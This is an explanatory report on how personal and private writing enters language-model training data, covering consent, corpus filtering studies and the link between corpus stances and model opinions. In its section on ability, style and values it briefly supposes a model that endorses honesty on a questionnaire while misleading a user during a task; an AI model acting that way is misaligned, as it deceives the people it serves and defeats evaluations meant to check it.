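# Whose Writing Shapes a Language Model's Values: Personal Text, Published Text and Consent

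## What private and personal text is, and how it gets into training data

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing, called its corpus. Some of the corpus, such as books, newspapers, scientific papers and official documents, went through an editor, publisher or institution before publication. Individuals posted other parts directly, as forum comments, blog posts and social media arguments. Developers have also begun to seek out writing that was never public, such as emails, office chats and conversations with AI assistants. Few of the people who wrote these texts agreed to their use in training.

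Researchers want to know whether this mixture affects the norms a model expresses, the character it presents and the moral judgments it gives. They also want to know whether a model would behave differently, in ways that matter for safety, if its developers used only text that someone had permitted them to use. Both questions require distinguishing casual personal writing and private text from "personal data", which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as information about an identifiable person. By that definition, a newspaper profile is full of personal data and an anonymous rant may contain none. Casual personal writing is unedited prose by individuals in their own voice, usually posted in public. Private text is writing meant for chosen recipients.

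### How a model learns from text

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word on average. The model reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then looks up the token the writer actually used and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would get a slightly higher probability next time. The size of the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. At a probability of 0.25 the penalty is about 1.39; at 0.5 it falls to about 0.69. Over a text of T tokens, pretraining drives down the average

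L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given everything before it". Nothing in this formula refers to truth, kindness or good prose. The target is always whatever the writer put next.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text a user supplies in roughly the same style. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on good answers to instructions and on people's preferences between answers, and reward it for completing tasks.

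The argument that a language model picks up writers' values along with their words starts from the fact that it is trained to predict the next word. Suppose a woman writes on a forum that her brother read her diary aloud at dinner, and a commenter replies, "Honestly, I think he was". Both "cruel" and "joking" would be grammatical, and which one comes next depends on what the commenter condemns and excuses. The commenter's earlier sentences and the habits of the forum contain clues. A model that has learned to use them will predict better than one that hasn't, so training for prediction also rewards some representation of what a writer would approve of.

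A model can represent a writer's values without holding them. A base model can continue a sermon or a racist tirade with equal fluency. On one theory of how assistants come by their values, post-training selects a single persona, a stable set of traits, values and style, from the many that a base model can reproduce. The argument from prediction shows only that text could carry values, not how large the effect is or whether a thousand forum comments count for more than a thousand editorials.

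### Posts, blogs, books and news

Most public writing reaches developers through crawling, in which a program visits web pages and copies them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces the route for one large dataset, DataComp CommonPool. Somebody uploads material to a website. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies the site into its archive of the web. A dataset's curators extract what they want from the archive, filter it and publish the result, and model developers download it. CommonPool holds 12.8 billion images with captions, but many text corpora start from the same archive.

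Hong and colleagues also distinguish four roles that the word "author" lumps together. The data subject is the person the material is about, the owner holds the copyright, the uploader put the material online, and the site host runs the website and sets its terms. One person can fill all four roles, as a blogger does on her own site. In the diary story above, the brother is a data subject who wrote nothing and may never learn that the post exists. When different people fill these roles, permission from one is little evidence of what the others want.

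Crawling also collects text that nobody meant to publish. Although CommonPool's curators had taken steps to protect privacy, Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in the dataset and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show people's résumés. They also describe a person who found their own leaked medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, and asked for them to be removed. One of that dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the files was responsible.

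A developer can also pay for public writing, both casual and edited. Social platforms can license posts that their users wrote, while news publishers license articles that they commissioned, as Axel Springer and the Associated Press have done. The blog post *Platforms are selling your work to AI vendors with impunity* argues that platforms and publishers have different incentives. A platform's value comes from its software and its users, so it loses little by selling access to their posts, whereas a publisher that sells its articles is selling its own product. Users usually agree to a platform's deal by having accepted its terms of service. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, observe that ordinary users are often not fully aware of what they are agreeing to in such terms.

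Some developers own the platform their training text comes from and need no licence from anyone else. In *Поздравляем, мы теперь биоматериал для ChatGPT*, published on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) recalls that Meta planned in 2025 to train models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU without first asking for their consent. The privacy group noyb demanded that Meta obtain explicit permission.

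Loakman and Lin describe how Anthropic bought printed books and scanned them for training data, destroying the copies in the process, and relied on the American doctrine of fair use. Even when someone willingly sells a second-hand book, its author has agreed only to the original publication.

### Private messages, office archives and chats

AI agents, assistants that act in other programs on a user's behalf, are the newest route to private text. An agent that sorts someone's mail has to read it. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU privacy regulator for a number of global technology companies, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). It disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on data that these agents and similar tools would extract from private messaging services. The commission told the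 companies with these plans that training on private communications is a serious intrusion and "is not compliant with the GDPR", and after what it calls extensive engagement, they committed not to do it. It also obtained commitments from several companies about health data and other specially protected categories of data. It did not name any of the companies.

Part of the commission's objection concerns people who never used the agent. Anyone who writes to a user has a message in that user's inbox, and is unlikely to know that software can read it. Even a user who agreed to everything could not agree on behalf of the people who write to them. The statement is weak evidence about existing models, because it concerns plans that the companies have dropped and does not show that any current model learned from private messages in this way. The commission has so far relied on commitments, but has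 kept further regulatory action as an option.

Seventeen days earlier, a bankruptcy judge in New York had approved the sale of Spirit Airlines' internal data to Google. The airline shut down in May 2026 and put the data up for sale. Google agreed to pay $10 million for it and intends to use it to train models. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that the archive contains an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), both lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, point out in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that the first version of the sale agreement mentioned the privacy of consumers but not that of the employees who had written the messages.

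The flight attendants' union objected, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the sale. Google then agreed to leave out medical records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary files and identity documents. It also agreed to remove identifying details from the rest, let an independent assessor check the result, and not try to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. The union's withdrawal is the closest the writers came to giving consent, but the union represents only some of them and could not consent for people outside the airline whose messages were in its staff's inboxes.

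Smaller sales have become routine, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. One founder who closed a cryptocurrency start-up received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its files and Slack messages. The broker, SimpleClosure, has handled more than 150 such deals. It anonymises the material before sale, though Futurism's *Whale Fall* says only that it "supposedly" does. Some offers are much higher. According to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), in the Chinese business paper 科创板日报 (STAR Market Daily), the data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the chats, files and meeting transcripts of Warmly, a start-up that had announced its sale eight days before. Warmly's founder refused. The same article reports that another intermediary, Protege, has handled deals worth $100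 million or more this year, up from about $30 million at the same point in 2025, though that total covers many kinds of data.

Whether an office archive could affect a model's values depends partly on how the buyer uses it. Surge AI, one of the buyers, uses the material to build reinforcement-learning gyms, simulated workplaces in which an agent practises tasks and earns a reward for finishing them. The old messages provide the setting, and the model need not learn to predict them. The argument that prediction transmits values therefore applies only weakly to gyms, though it would apply fully if a company added the emails to a pretraining corpus. No company has released tests that compare real workplace data with alternatives, so nobody outside the buyers can yet judge its benefit.

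Lawmakers in Washington state have proposed a Worker Data Privacy Act that would bar employers from selling workers' communications, even with names removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, complains that current state law lets employers treat such messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

Developers don't need a crawler or a broker to get conversations with their assistants, because the conversations are already on their servers. These are unusual training text because the model wrote half of every exchange, but the human half can be as intimate as a letter. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that those prompts can include sensitive personal information. Whether a chat becomes training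 material often depends on a setting. The Irish commission reminds people that they have a right to opt out of model training and urges them to look up how each company lets them do so, advice that makes sense only where training is the default. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) finds that few rules directly govern what a chatbot may do with such personal information, such as using it to persuade or sell, so users have to rely on company promises.

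### Degrees of consent

These arrangements fall along a rough scale, from no permission at all to a specific yes.

| Form of consent | What the writer has done | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Web crawls, leaked files, archives that an employer sells |
| Platform terms | Accepted general conditions on opening an account | Posts that a platform licenses or uses itself |
| Opt-out | Left a setting alone, or did not object | Chats with assistants |
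| Open licence | Published on terms that let anyone reuse the text | Wikipedia, open-access papers, some blogs |
| Individual agreement | Said yes to this use, knowing what it was | Writers whom a developer commissions or pays |

Some of these steps show a writer's consent to training better than others. Hong and colleagues note that many scholars do not regard an opt-out as meaningful consent, because people must first find out that a dataset contains their information and then work to get it removed. A website's host can use a file called robots.txt to turn crawlers away, but the file records the host's wishes, and the host may never have asked the people who post there. An open licence does give permission, but many writers granted theirs before language models existed and had human readers in mind. Only individual agreement ensures that the writer was considering training when giving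 permission.

The GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest". The company must name a lawful aim, show that the processing is necessary, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the aim. AI developers already rely on this ground, but lawyers dispute whether it covers training. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the dispute in a package of amendments, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks. A new Article 88c would state explicitly that legitimate interest can cover the development and operation of AI.

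National governments at first opposed the new article in their draft of 15 April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. By September they had accepted a shorter version, numbered 88 bis. Antipov compares that draft with the Commission's text and finds several safeguards missing from the article itself, including special protection for children, the duty to minimise data and the unconditional right to object, which remains only in the preamble as one possible measure. The governments agreed on their common position on 21 October, when the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Developers would not need consent under that position, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains, and noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation".

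None of this is law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. KIberblick expects that to happen in February 2027, citing Rudl (2026), *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Even if adopted, the new article would not by itself overturn the Irish commission's view of private messages, because a company would still have to show that its interest outweighs the rights of the people who wrote them.

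Loakman and Lin's survey suggests that many people want a standard of consent near the top of the scale. Of 212 members of the public, 90% opposed letting companies train on public material without explicit consent, and 4% were in favour. Among 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour. Loakman and Lin present these figures as views on copyrighted material and copyright holders' consent. But the survey question was whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", with social media posts as the first example, "without explicit informed consent", and it did not mention copyright. The answers are therefore weak evidence about copyright, and more direct evidence about casual personal writing than the paper's summary suggests. The question also offered no middle option, so it does not show how many of the 90% would accept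 an opt-out or an open licence.

The percentages describe only the people who answered the survey. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, looked for more members of the public on Reddit and on SurveySwap, a site for exchanging questionnaires, and asked everyone to pass the survey on. The survey ran in 2025, in English only. Most respondents were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. Because the two groups were recruited partly through different channels, the difference between them is also only suggestive.

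### Ability, style and values

Studies of training text may measure a model's ability, style or values, and a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about another. Ability is how well a model performs tasks, such as answering exam questions, writing code or resolving a customer's complaint. Developers choose their data largely to improve ability, and buyers of office archives have the same aim. Style is how the output sounds, including its length, formality and slang. Values are what a model favours, and researchers measure them with opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, trait questionnaires or observations of behaviour. These measures can give different results, since a model can endorse honesty on a questionnaire and still mislead a user during a task.

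Extra training on forum posts might make a model worse at mathematics, more prone to swearing, and more lenient when judging a liar. Any of these changes could occur without the others. One change can also distort the measurement of another. If a model has only picked up a forum's bluntness, it may choose harsher wording on a personality test, and a researcher who scores the answers may record a change of tone as a change of character.

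## Whose writing training corpora contain, and what filters remove

Outsiders know what goes into a corpus mainly because a few developers publish theirs. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released one called Dolma for researchers to study. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists six sources totalling 3,059 billion tokens. The discussion site Reddit supplied 89 billion of these, or about 2.9%, which is fifteen times as many as the public-domain books from Project Gutenberg supplied. Reddit's share of documents is higher, at 8.6%, because its posts are roughly 240 tokens each, while a book has more than 100,000.

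Neither figure includes most of the casual writing in Dolma. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 81% of its tokens, and Soldaini and colleagues put them all in one category, whether a page is a blog post about a divorce or a newspaper report about divorce law.

The same institute's later pretraining corpora have no separate Reddit source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources for the OLMo 2 models, including web pages that a classifier ranked in the top 10%. The next corpus, Dolma 3, has 5.93 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how much the developers changed the proportions of the text they had collected.

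| Source in Dolma 3 | Share of collected text | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 87% | 76% |
| Academic PDFs | 10% | 14% |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Reddit data appears again in midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens after pretraining. The developers chose academically relevant forums and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of the midtraining data. This rewriting may preserve what the users knew, but it discards most of how they spoke and argued.

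### Sorting web pages by kind

Finding the personal writing inside a crawl requires a classifier that can tell a blog from an online shop. Linguists already classify texts by register, a variety of text defined by its situation of use. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses the CORE scheme, which has nine main registers and 25 subregisters. The paper's classifier scores each page for every register and assigns every label that scores above 0.4, so a page can have several labels or none.

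In the English part of HPLT v2, a large web corpus, this method finds about 695 billion tokens of informational description, 545 billion of narrative, 416 billion of opinion and 314 billion of interactive discussion. Opinion is about as plentiful as news, a subregister of narrative with 404 billion tokens. Because labels overlap, these counts do not convert neatly into percentages. The registers also don't separate casual from edited text, since narrative covers both news and blogs, and opinion includes both sermons and reviews. Myntti and colleagues sorted the pages to train a separate model on each register.

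*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each web page exactly one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, for 576 combinations. The format covers the page's style, purpose and origin. Wettig and colleagues had a very large model label 80,000 pages from written definitions, then trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. They ran the classifier over 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, after rough cleaning and removal of duplicates.

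Personal blogs were the largest format, at 22.9% of the text. Product pages made up 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, and comment sections, which include discussion forums, 8.3%. Personal blogs, comment sections, user reviews, question-and-answer forums and individuals' "about me" pages together make up about 35%. News, professional nonfiction, encyclopedic articles and academic writing together make up about 22%. If Dolma's web pages had the same mix of formats, personal formats would make up about 28% of that corpus, roughly ten times Reddit's share. This estimate is rough because Soldaini and colleagues cleaned their pages differently.

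The labels are also imperfect. WebOrganizer defines a personal blog by its individual author and typical content, so a lawyer's carefully revised essay may count as one. The large model was at least 75% confident about the format of 79% of pages, and the small classifier agreed with it on 92% of those. Agreement is presumably lower on the remaining pages.

### From crawl to training mix

A page's presence in the crawl is a poor guide to its weight in training. Dolma 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents that Common Crawl had gathered up to the end of 2024. Sites that block crawlers were already largely missing from that collection.

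Rule-based filters first removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, and pages full of symbols or repeated text. A language classifier then kept only the pages it identified as English. These steps left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the total.

Deduplication came next. The first pass removed exact copies, which made up two-thirds of the remaining documents. A second removed near-copies, such as the same article under different headers, and a third cut long passages that recurred across pages, leaving about 9.7 billion documents. Deduplication mainly reduces republished text, so a news-agency report that fifty papers carry may shrink to a single copy, while a comment that appears once is unaffected.

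A quality classifier then scored every page. The developers trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from examples of good text, which came from three collections of chatbot conversations and from ELI5, a set of Reddit answers that explain things in simple terms. "Quality" in Dolma 3 therefore means resemblance to a helpful answer. The developers divided the pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 tiers by score.

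Olmo 3's developers chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and testing them on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. The mixture that performed best gave much more weight to science and software. They then repeated the pages with the highest scores. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. The final mix has 3.87 billion documents, counting repeats. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, found 1.26 billion distinct documents in it, so each one appears about three times on average.

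The combined effect is a product. Suppose source i has nᵢ tokens after rough cleaning, a fraction dᵢ survives deduplication, a fraction qᵢ of that passes the quality filter, and each surviving token appears cᵢ times on average. Its final share of the corpus is

wᵢ = nᵢdᵢqᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼdⱼqⱼcⱼ

where the sum runs over all sources. The following numbers are invented, in billions of tokens.

| Source | Cleaned crawl | After deduplication | After quality filter | Average copies | In the final mix | Final share |
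|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | 200 | 180 | 18 | 1 | 18 | 7.5% |
| News articles | 200 | 100 | 40 | 3 | 120 | 50% |
| Everything else | 600 | 300 | 60 | 1.7 | 102 | 42.5% |

Forums and news both start at 20%, but news ends with almost seven times the weight, even though it lost more to deduplication. If the developer switched to a filter that passes 40% of forum text and 10% of news, and repeated the forum text three times, the same crawl would produce a mix with 66% forum comments and 3% news.

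### Whose pages the filters cut

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 (2020) compared web pages with Wikipedia, books and articles that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are useful here because they share a genre, but their writers live in very different places.

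The filter scored articles higher if they came from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas, but each effect was small. Doubling local home values was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score, as was a 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with degrees. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's score depended on much more than local wealth.

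In a second analysis, of 10,000 opinion articles from these newspapers, those that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about five points lower than those that did not, with topic and length held constant. Topic had a larger effect. An article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points above one about food. Scores did not differ detectably between news outlets with good and bad records for accuracy. Soldaini and colleagues cite this work when they object to the term "quality filter" and call the underlying criteria "inherently ideological".

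School newspapers are a narrow genre, and a postcode is weak evidence about a particular student, so Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used website owners' descriptions of themselves. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, 2.6 million of them by individuals, and extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations. They then tested how ten filters treated another page from each site.

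Lucy and colleagues expected organisations' pages to do better, because organisations can afford editors, but individuals' pages did better under every filter. A set of rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, for instance, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Individuals' pages still did better under nearly all the filters when the researchers compared pages on the same topic. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

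This and the penalty for "I" and "you" can both be true, because the two studies compared personal writing with different things. Many organisations' pages sell products, whereas the school articles were compared with other journalism. The results for the GPT-3-style filter in *AboutMe* fit this explanation. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, they kept 27% of pages from news and media sites. When they removed only the bottom tenth, they lost 16% of pages from a group of sites whose owners described them as blogs. Personal writing thus appears to score above sales copy and below the news.

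The share of pages removed also varied with the writer's occupation and location. Cutting the bottom tenth of pages removed a third of those by home inspectors. A filter based on Wikipedia alone removed about a fifth of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". One language filter removed pages linked to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages linked to Northern Europe, although every page had already passed another test for English. Some of the rejected pages mixed languages, and others only contained unfamiliar names.

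*AboutMe* covers only sites with an "about" page, so it provides little evidence about forum comments or social media posts. It also tests each filter alone, while developers apply several in sequence. Lucy and colleagues add that exclusion is not always a loss, because some writers would rather not contribute to a language model. A filter may happen to exclude these writers, but their preferences don't affect what it removes.

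Filters can also change which people a corpus describes. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) matched the names in five samples of about 100,000 English web pages with records of gender and origin, then measured how many mentions seven filters would remove. Five of the filters target harmful content, and each of these removed a larger share of mentions of some group of women than of any group of men. One of them, a list of obscene words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The other four harmful-content filters each removed less than 1% of any group's mentions, so the absolute differences were small.

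The two quality filters in the study removed far more text, and more of it concerned men. The filter that compared pages with articles popular on Reddit cut 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. Neither was a good substitute for a harm filter. A filter based on Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that the other methods had flagged as harmful. All these figures describe people notable enough to appear in Wikipedia, not the people who wrote the pages.

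### Newer filters pull in different directions

Developers of open corpora have since moved away from using Wikipedia and books as the standard for good text. For the original Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues avoided quality classifiers and relied on rules, such as dropping paragraphs that do not end in punctuation. Of two newer classifiers, FineWeb-Edu predicts how educational a language model would rate a page, and the DCLM filter selects text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, along with ELI5 answers. Wettig and colleagues applied each classifier to the same crawl and kept about the top-scoring 15%.

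| Format | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Professional nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Encyclopedic articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

With the same grouping as before, FineWeb-Edu reduces the personal formats from 35% to 22% and raises the edited formats to 45%, twice the personal share. DCLM raises the personal formats to 43% and the edited formats to 27%, so personal writing clearly predominates. Pages about social life, such as family and relationships, fall from 4.8% to 1.3% under FineWeb-Edu but only to 4.4% under DCLM.

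In tests with small models, both filters raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks, from 51.6% to 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and to 55.1% with DCLM. A developer who chooses between them by benchmark score will therefore substantially change the balance of personal and edited writing, perhaps without noticing. Wettig and colleagues also trained a model on randomly chosen pages that matched FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats. It achieved 84% of the filter's gain, so FineWeb-Edu works mostly by changing the mix of text types. A model matched to DCLM's mix achieved 35% of that filter's gain, which suggests that DCLM depends more on choosing particular pages within each type.

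The classifier for Dolma 3 follows the DCLM design and adds more chatbot conversations to its examples, so it may also favour blogs and forums. The extra weight on science and software probably reduces that effect. The developers divided web pages by topic, not format, so they never directly set the share of personal writing in the mix.

### Private correspondence in a standard corpus

Almost all the text discussed so far was public when a crawler found it. The best-known exception is the email of Enron, an American energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after an accounting fraud. According to *Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails* (2024), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released about 619,000 Enron employees' messages in May 2002 as part of its investigation. Researchers have cleaned the collection in different ways. The 2024 paper uses a version with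 517,431 messages, whereas *A survey of statistical network models* (2009) describes a cleaned set of 200,399.

The emails later became part of the Pile, an open corpus of about 800 gigabytes. *The Pile* (2021) describes extracting the body of each email and treating it as a separate document. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX among the models trained on the corpus. Text that employees wrote for colleagues became evidence, then research material and finally training data, and a regulator's decision made this possible without the writers' permission.

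The Enron emails show that private text has entered pretraining, but they are poor evidence about its influence because they make up well under 1% of the Pile and come from the staff of one company. The Spirit Airlines archive holds roughly 200 times as many emails as the larger version of the Enron set.

The developers of Dolma 3 tried to keep such material out of their academic PDFs. They first used a language model to find documents that contained sensitive personal information or linked it to an individual. They then checked whether each document was of a type intended for the public, which few filters consider. A conference paper that named its authors' employers could stay, but a bank statement with the same details was removed. The crawl had started with academic sites and bypassed no paywalls, and the procedure removed 4.9% of its PDFs, or more than seven million documents.

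### What closed developers withhold

No comparable figures exist for the leading commercial models. In 2024 Soldaini and colleagues reported that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, not even its size. Companies that released their models for download, such as Meta with Llama 2, had also withheld the training text.

Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers were disclosing less about filtering over time. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not describe how the developers removed harmful text from pretraining data. For Gemini, Google stated only that it filtered according to its own policies. These are older models, but the developers of their successors still keep their corpora private.

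Outsiders can use the open corpora to guess what closed ones contain, because many developers start from the same crawl. But a company can add licensed forum posts, scanned books or its own users' chats, and its choice of filter alone can double the share of personal writing. Unless the company discloses its sources and filters, outsiders who see a commercial model express a moral view cannot tell how much of its corpus came from people writing casually about their own lives.

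## Comparing opinions in training text with the opinions of models

When a developer publishes both a model and its corpus, researchers can measure the opinions in the text, ask the model about the same issues and see whether the two agree. Because this comparison doesn't change the training, it can show that a corpus and a model lean the same way, but not that the corpus caused the model's lean.

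### The political lean of OLMo 2's training data

Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They took random samples of documents from the pretraining, midtraining and fine-tuning data, and all the data from the preference stage of post-training. They kept only English text and left out code. They then used Meta's Llama 3.3 to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The "neutral" label covered both non-political documents and those with no evident lean.

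| Training data | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Share with either lean | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 5.8% | 2.8 |
| Midtraining | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 7.0% | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 1.6% | 11.8 |
| Preferences | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 2.1% | 6.3 |

The left-leaning skew is stronger in edited news than in blogs. Among the 25 websites that supplied the most documents, blog hosts such as BlogSpot and WordPress accounted for 12% of left-leaning pretraining documents and 17% of right-leaning ones. For leading news outlets, the shares were 11% and 7%. With the totals in the table, these shares imply a left-to-right ratio of about two to one for blog documents and more than four to one for news articles. In the midtraining data, which the developers filtered more strictly, the blogs are about evenly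 balanced, while left-leaning news articles outnumber right-leaning ones by dozens to one. The comparison between personal and edited writing is rough, because these sites supplied only some of the political documents and blog hosts also carry organisations' pages.

Classifier errors could make the measured skew too large or too small. In a later version of the paper, Ceron and colleagues used newer models as classifiers and tested them on news articles that people had labelled. One model recognised 73% of the right-leaning articles but 51% of the left-leaning ones, so missed documents would tend to make a leftward skew look smaller. But it also labelled 10% of the neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. Since neutral documents make up about 94% of the pretraining sample, even a much lower rate of such errors could account for many of the documents counted as political.

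To check their results without using the classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 news outlets whose political lean they knew. In Dolma 3, 85% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) leaned left, so the choice of outlets may explain much of the result.

### Matching stances on particular issues

Ceron and colleagues also classified the documents' stances on eight policies. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the stance of the data is

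(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 to 1. In the pretraining sample, 1,513 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 376 opposed it, for a stance of 0.60. On law and order, 1,310 documents in favour and 1,774 against give −0.15.

Ceron and colleagues scored the models on statements from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties, in seven EU countries. OLMo 2's answers favoured welfare spending, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics and limits on immigration. Across the eight policies, the correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models averaged 0.90, where 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. It was 0.88 for the base model and 0.93 after preference training. They infer that political leanings form during pretraining. In the later version, which covers Olmo 3,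 Falcon2 and Pythia, the average was 0.88, but the correlation for Pythia, a base model trained on the Pile, was not statistically significant.

With only eight policies, the correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.98 by the usual formula. Opinions on these policies also aren't independent, since people who favour welfare spending often oppose strict limits on immigration. Any model that generally leans left, for whatever reason, would therefore match this corpus well.

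The corpora also take similar stances. In the later version, the average correlation between two pretraining datasets was 0.96, so a model's answers could match a corpus it was not trained on almost as well as its own. The Pile's stances correlate at 0.95 with those of Dolma 3, yet Pythia's answers do not reliably follow the Pile's stances. This may be because Pythia's answers are too inconsistent, a problem that Ceron and colleagues also noticed in OLMo 2's base model.

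In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' opinions with those in corpora and those of the public. For each of 32 US Supreme Court cases, they searched five corpora for keywords and had Llama 3 rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. They then asked eight models about the cases, using survey questions that at least 1,500 Americans had answered. The opinions of two OLMo models correlated with those in their own training corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63, but did not correlate significantly with the public's.

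This result seems to favour training text as the source of the models' opinions, but a match does not show which corpus shaped a model. GPT-4o, whose corpus is secret, also matched Dolma and two other corpora better than it matched any human group, though it may well have trained on many of the same web pages. The larger version of Llama 3 correlated at 0.53 with a stand-in for its training corpus and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that Xu and colleagues found could be due to chance.

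Post-training is another possible source of the lean. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that aligning a model inevitably moves it to the left. Training for truthfulness may also contribute. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which it strengthened the leftward lean of larger models. If so, a model might support climate policy because it learned climate science rather than because its corpus contained more opinion pieces by environmentalists. The result for OLMo 2's base model is evidence that post-training is not the only source. The base model's stances were somewhat weaker than those of the post-trained versions, but Ceron and colleagues could not tell whether post-training had strengthened the lean or only made the answers more consistent.

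Both studies also depend on separating text that mentions a view from text that endorses it. A newspaper may quote a speech against immigration in a report on the protests it provoked, and a search for "capital punishment" finds court reports as well as arguments. Ceron and colleagues' original stance classifier averaged 65% on a score that penalizes both missed documents and false alarms, and only 53% for law and order. When Xu and colleagues checked 80 documents by hand, their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.68. Even perfect labels would not remove the difficulty, because pretraining teaches a model to predict the quoted speech as much as the reporter's own words.

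### Models and groups of Americans

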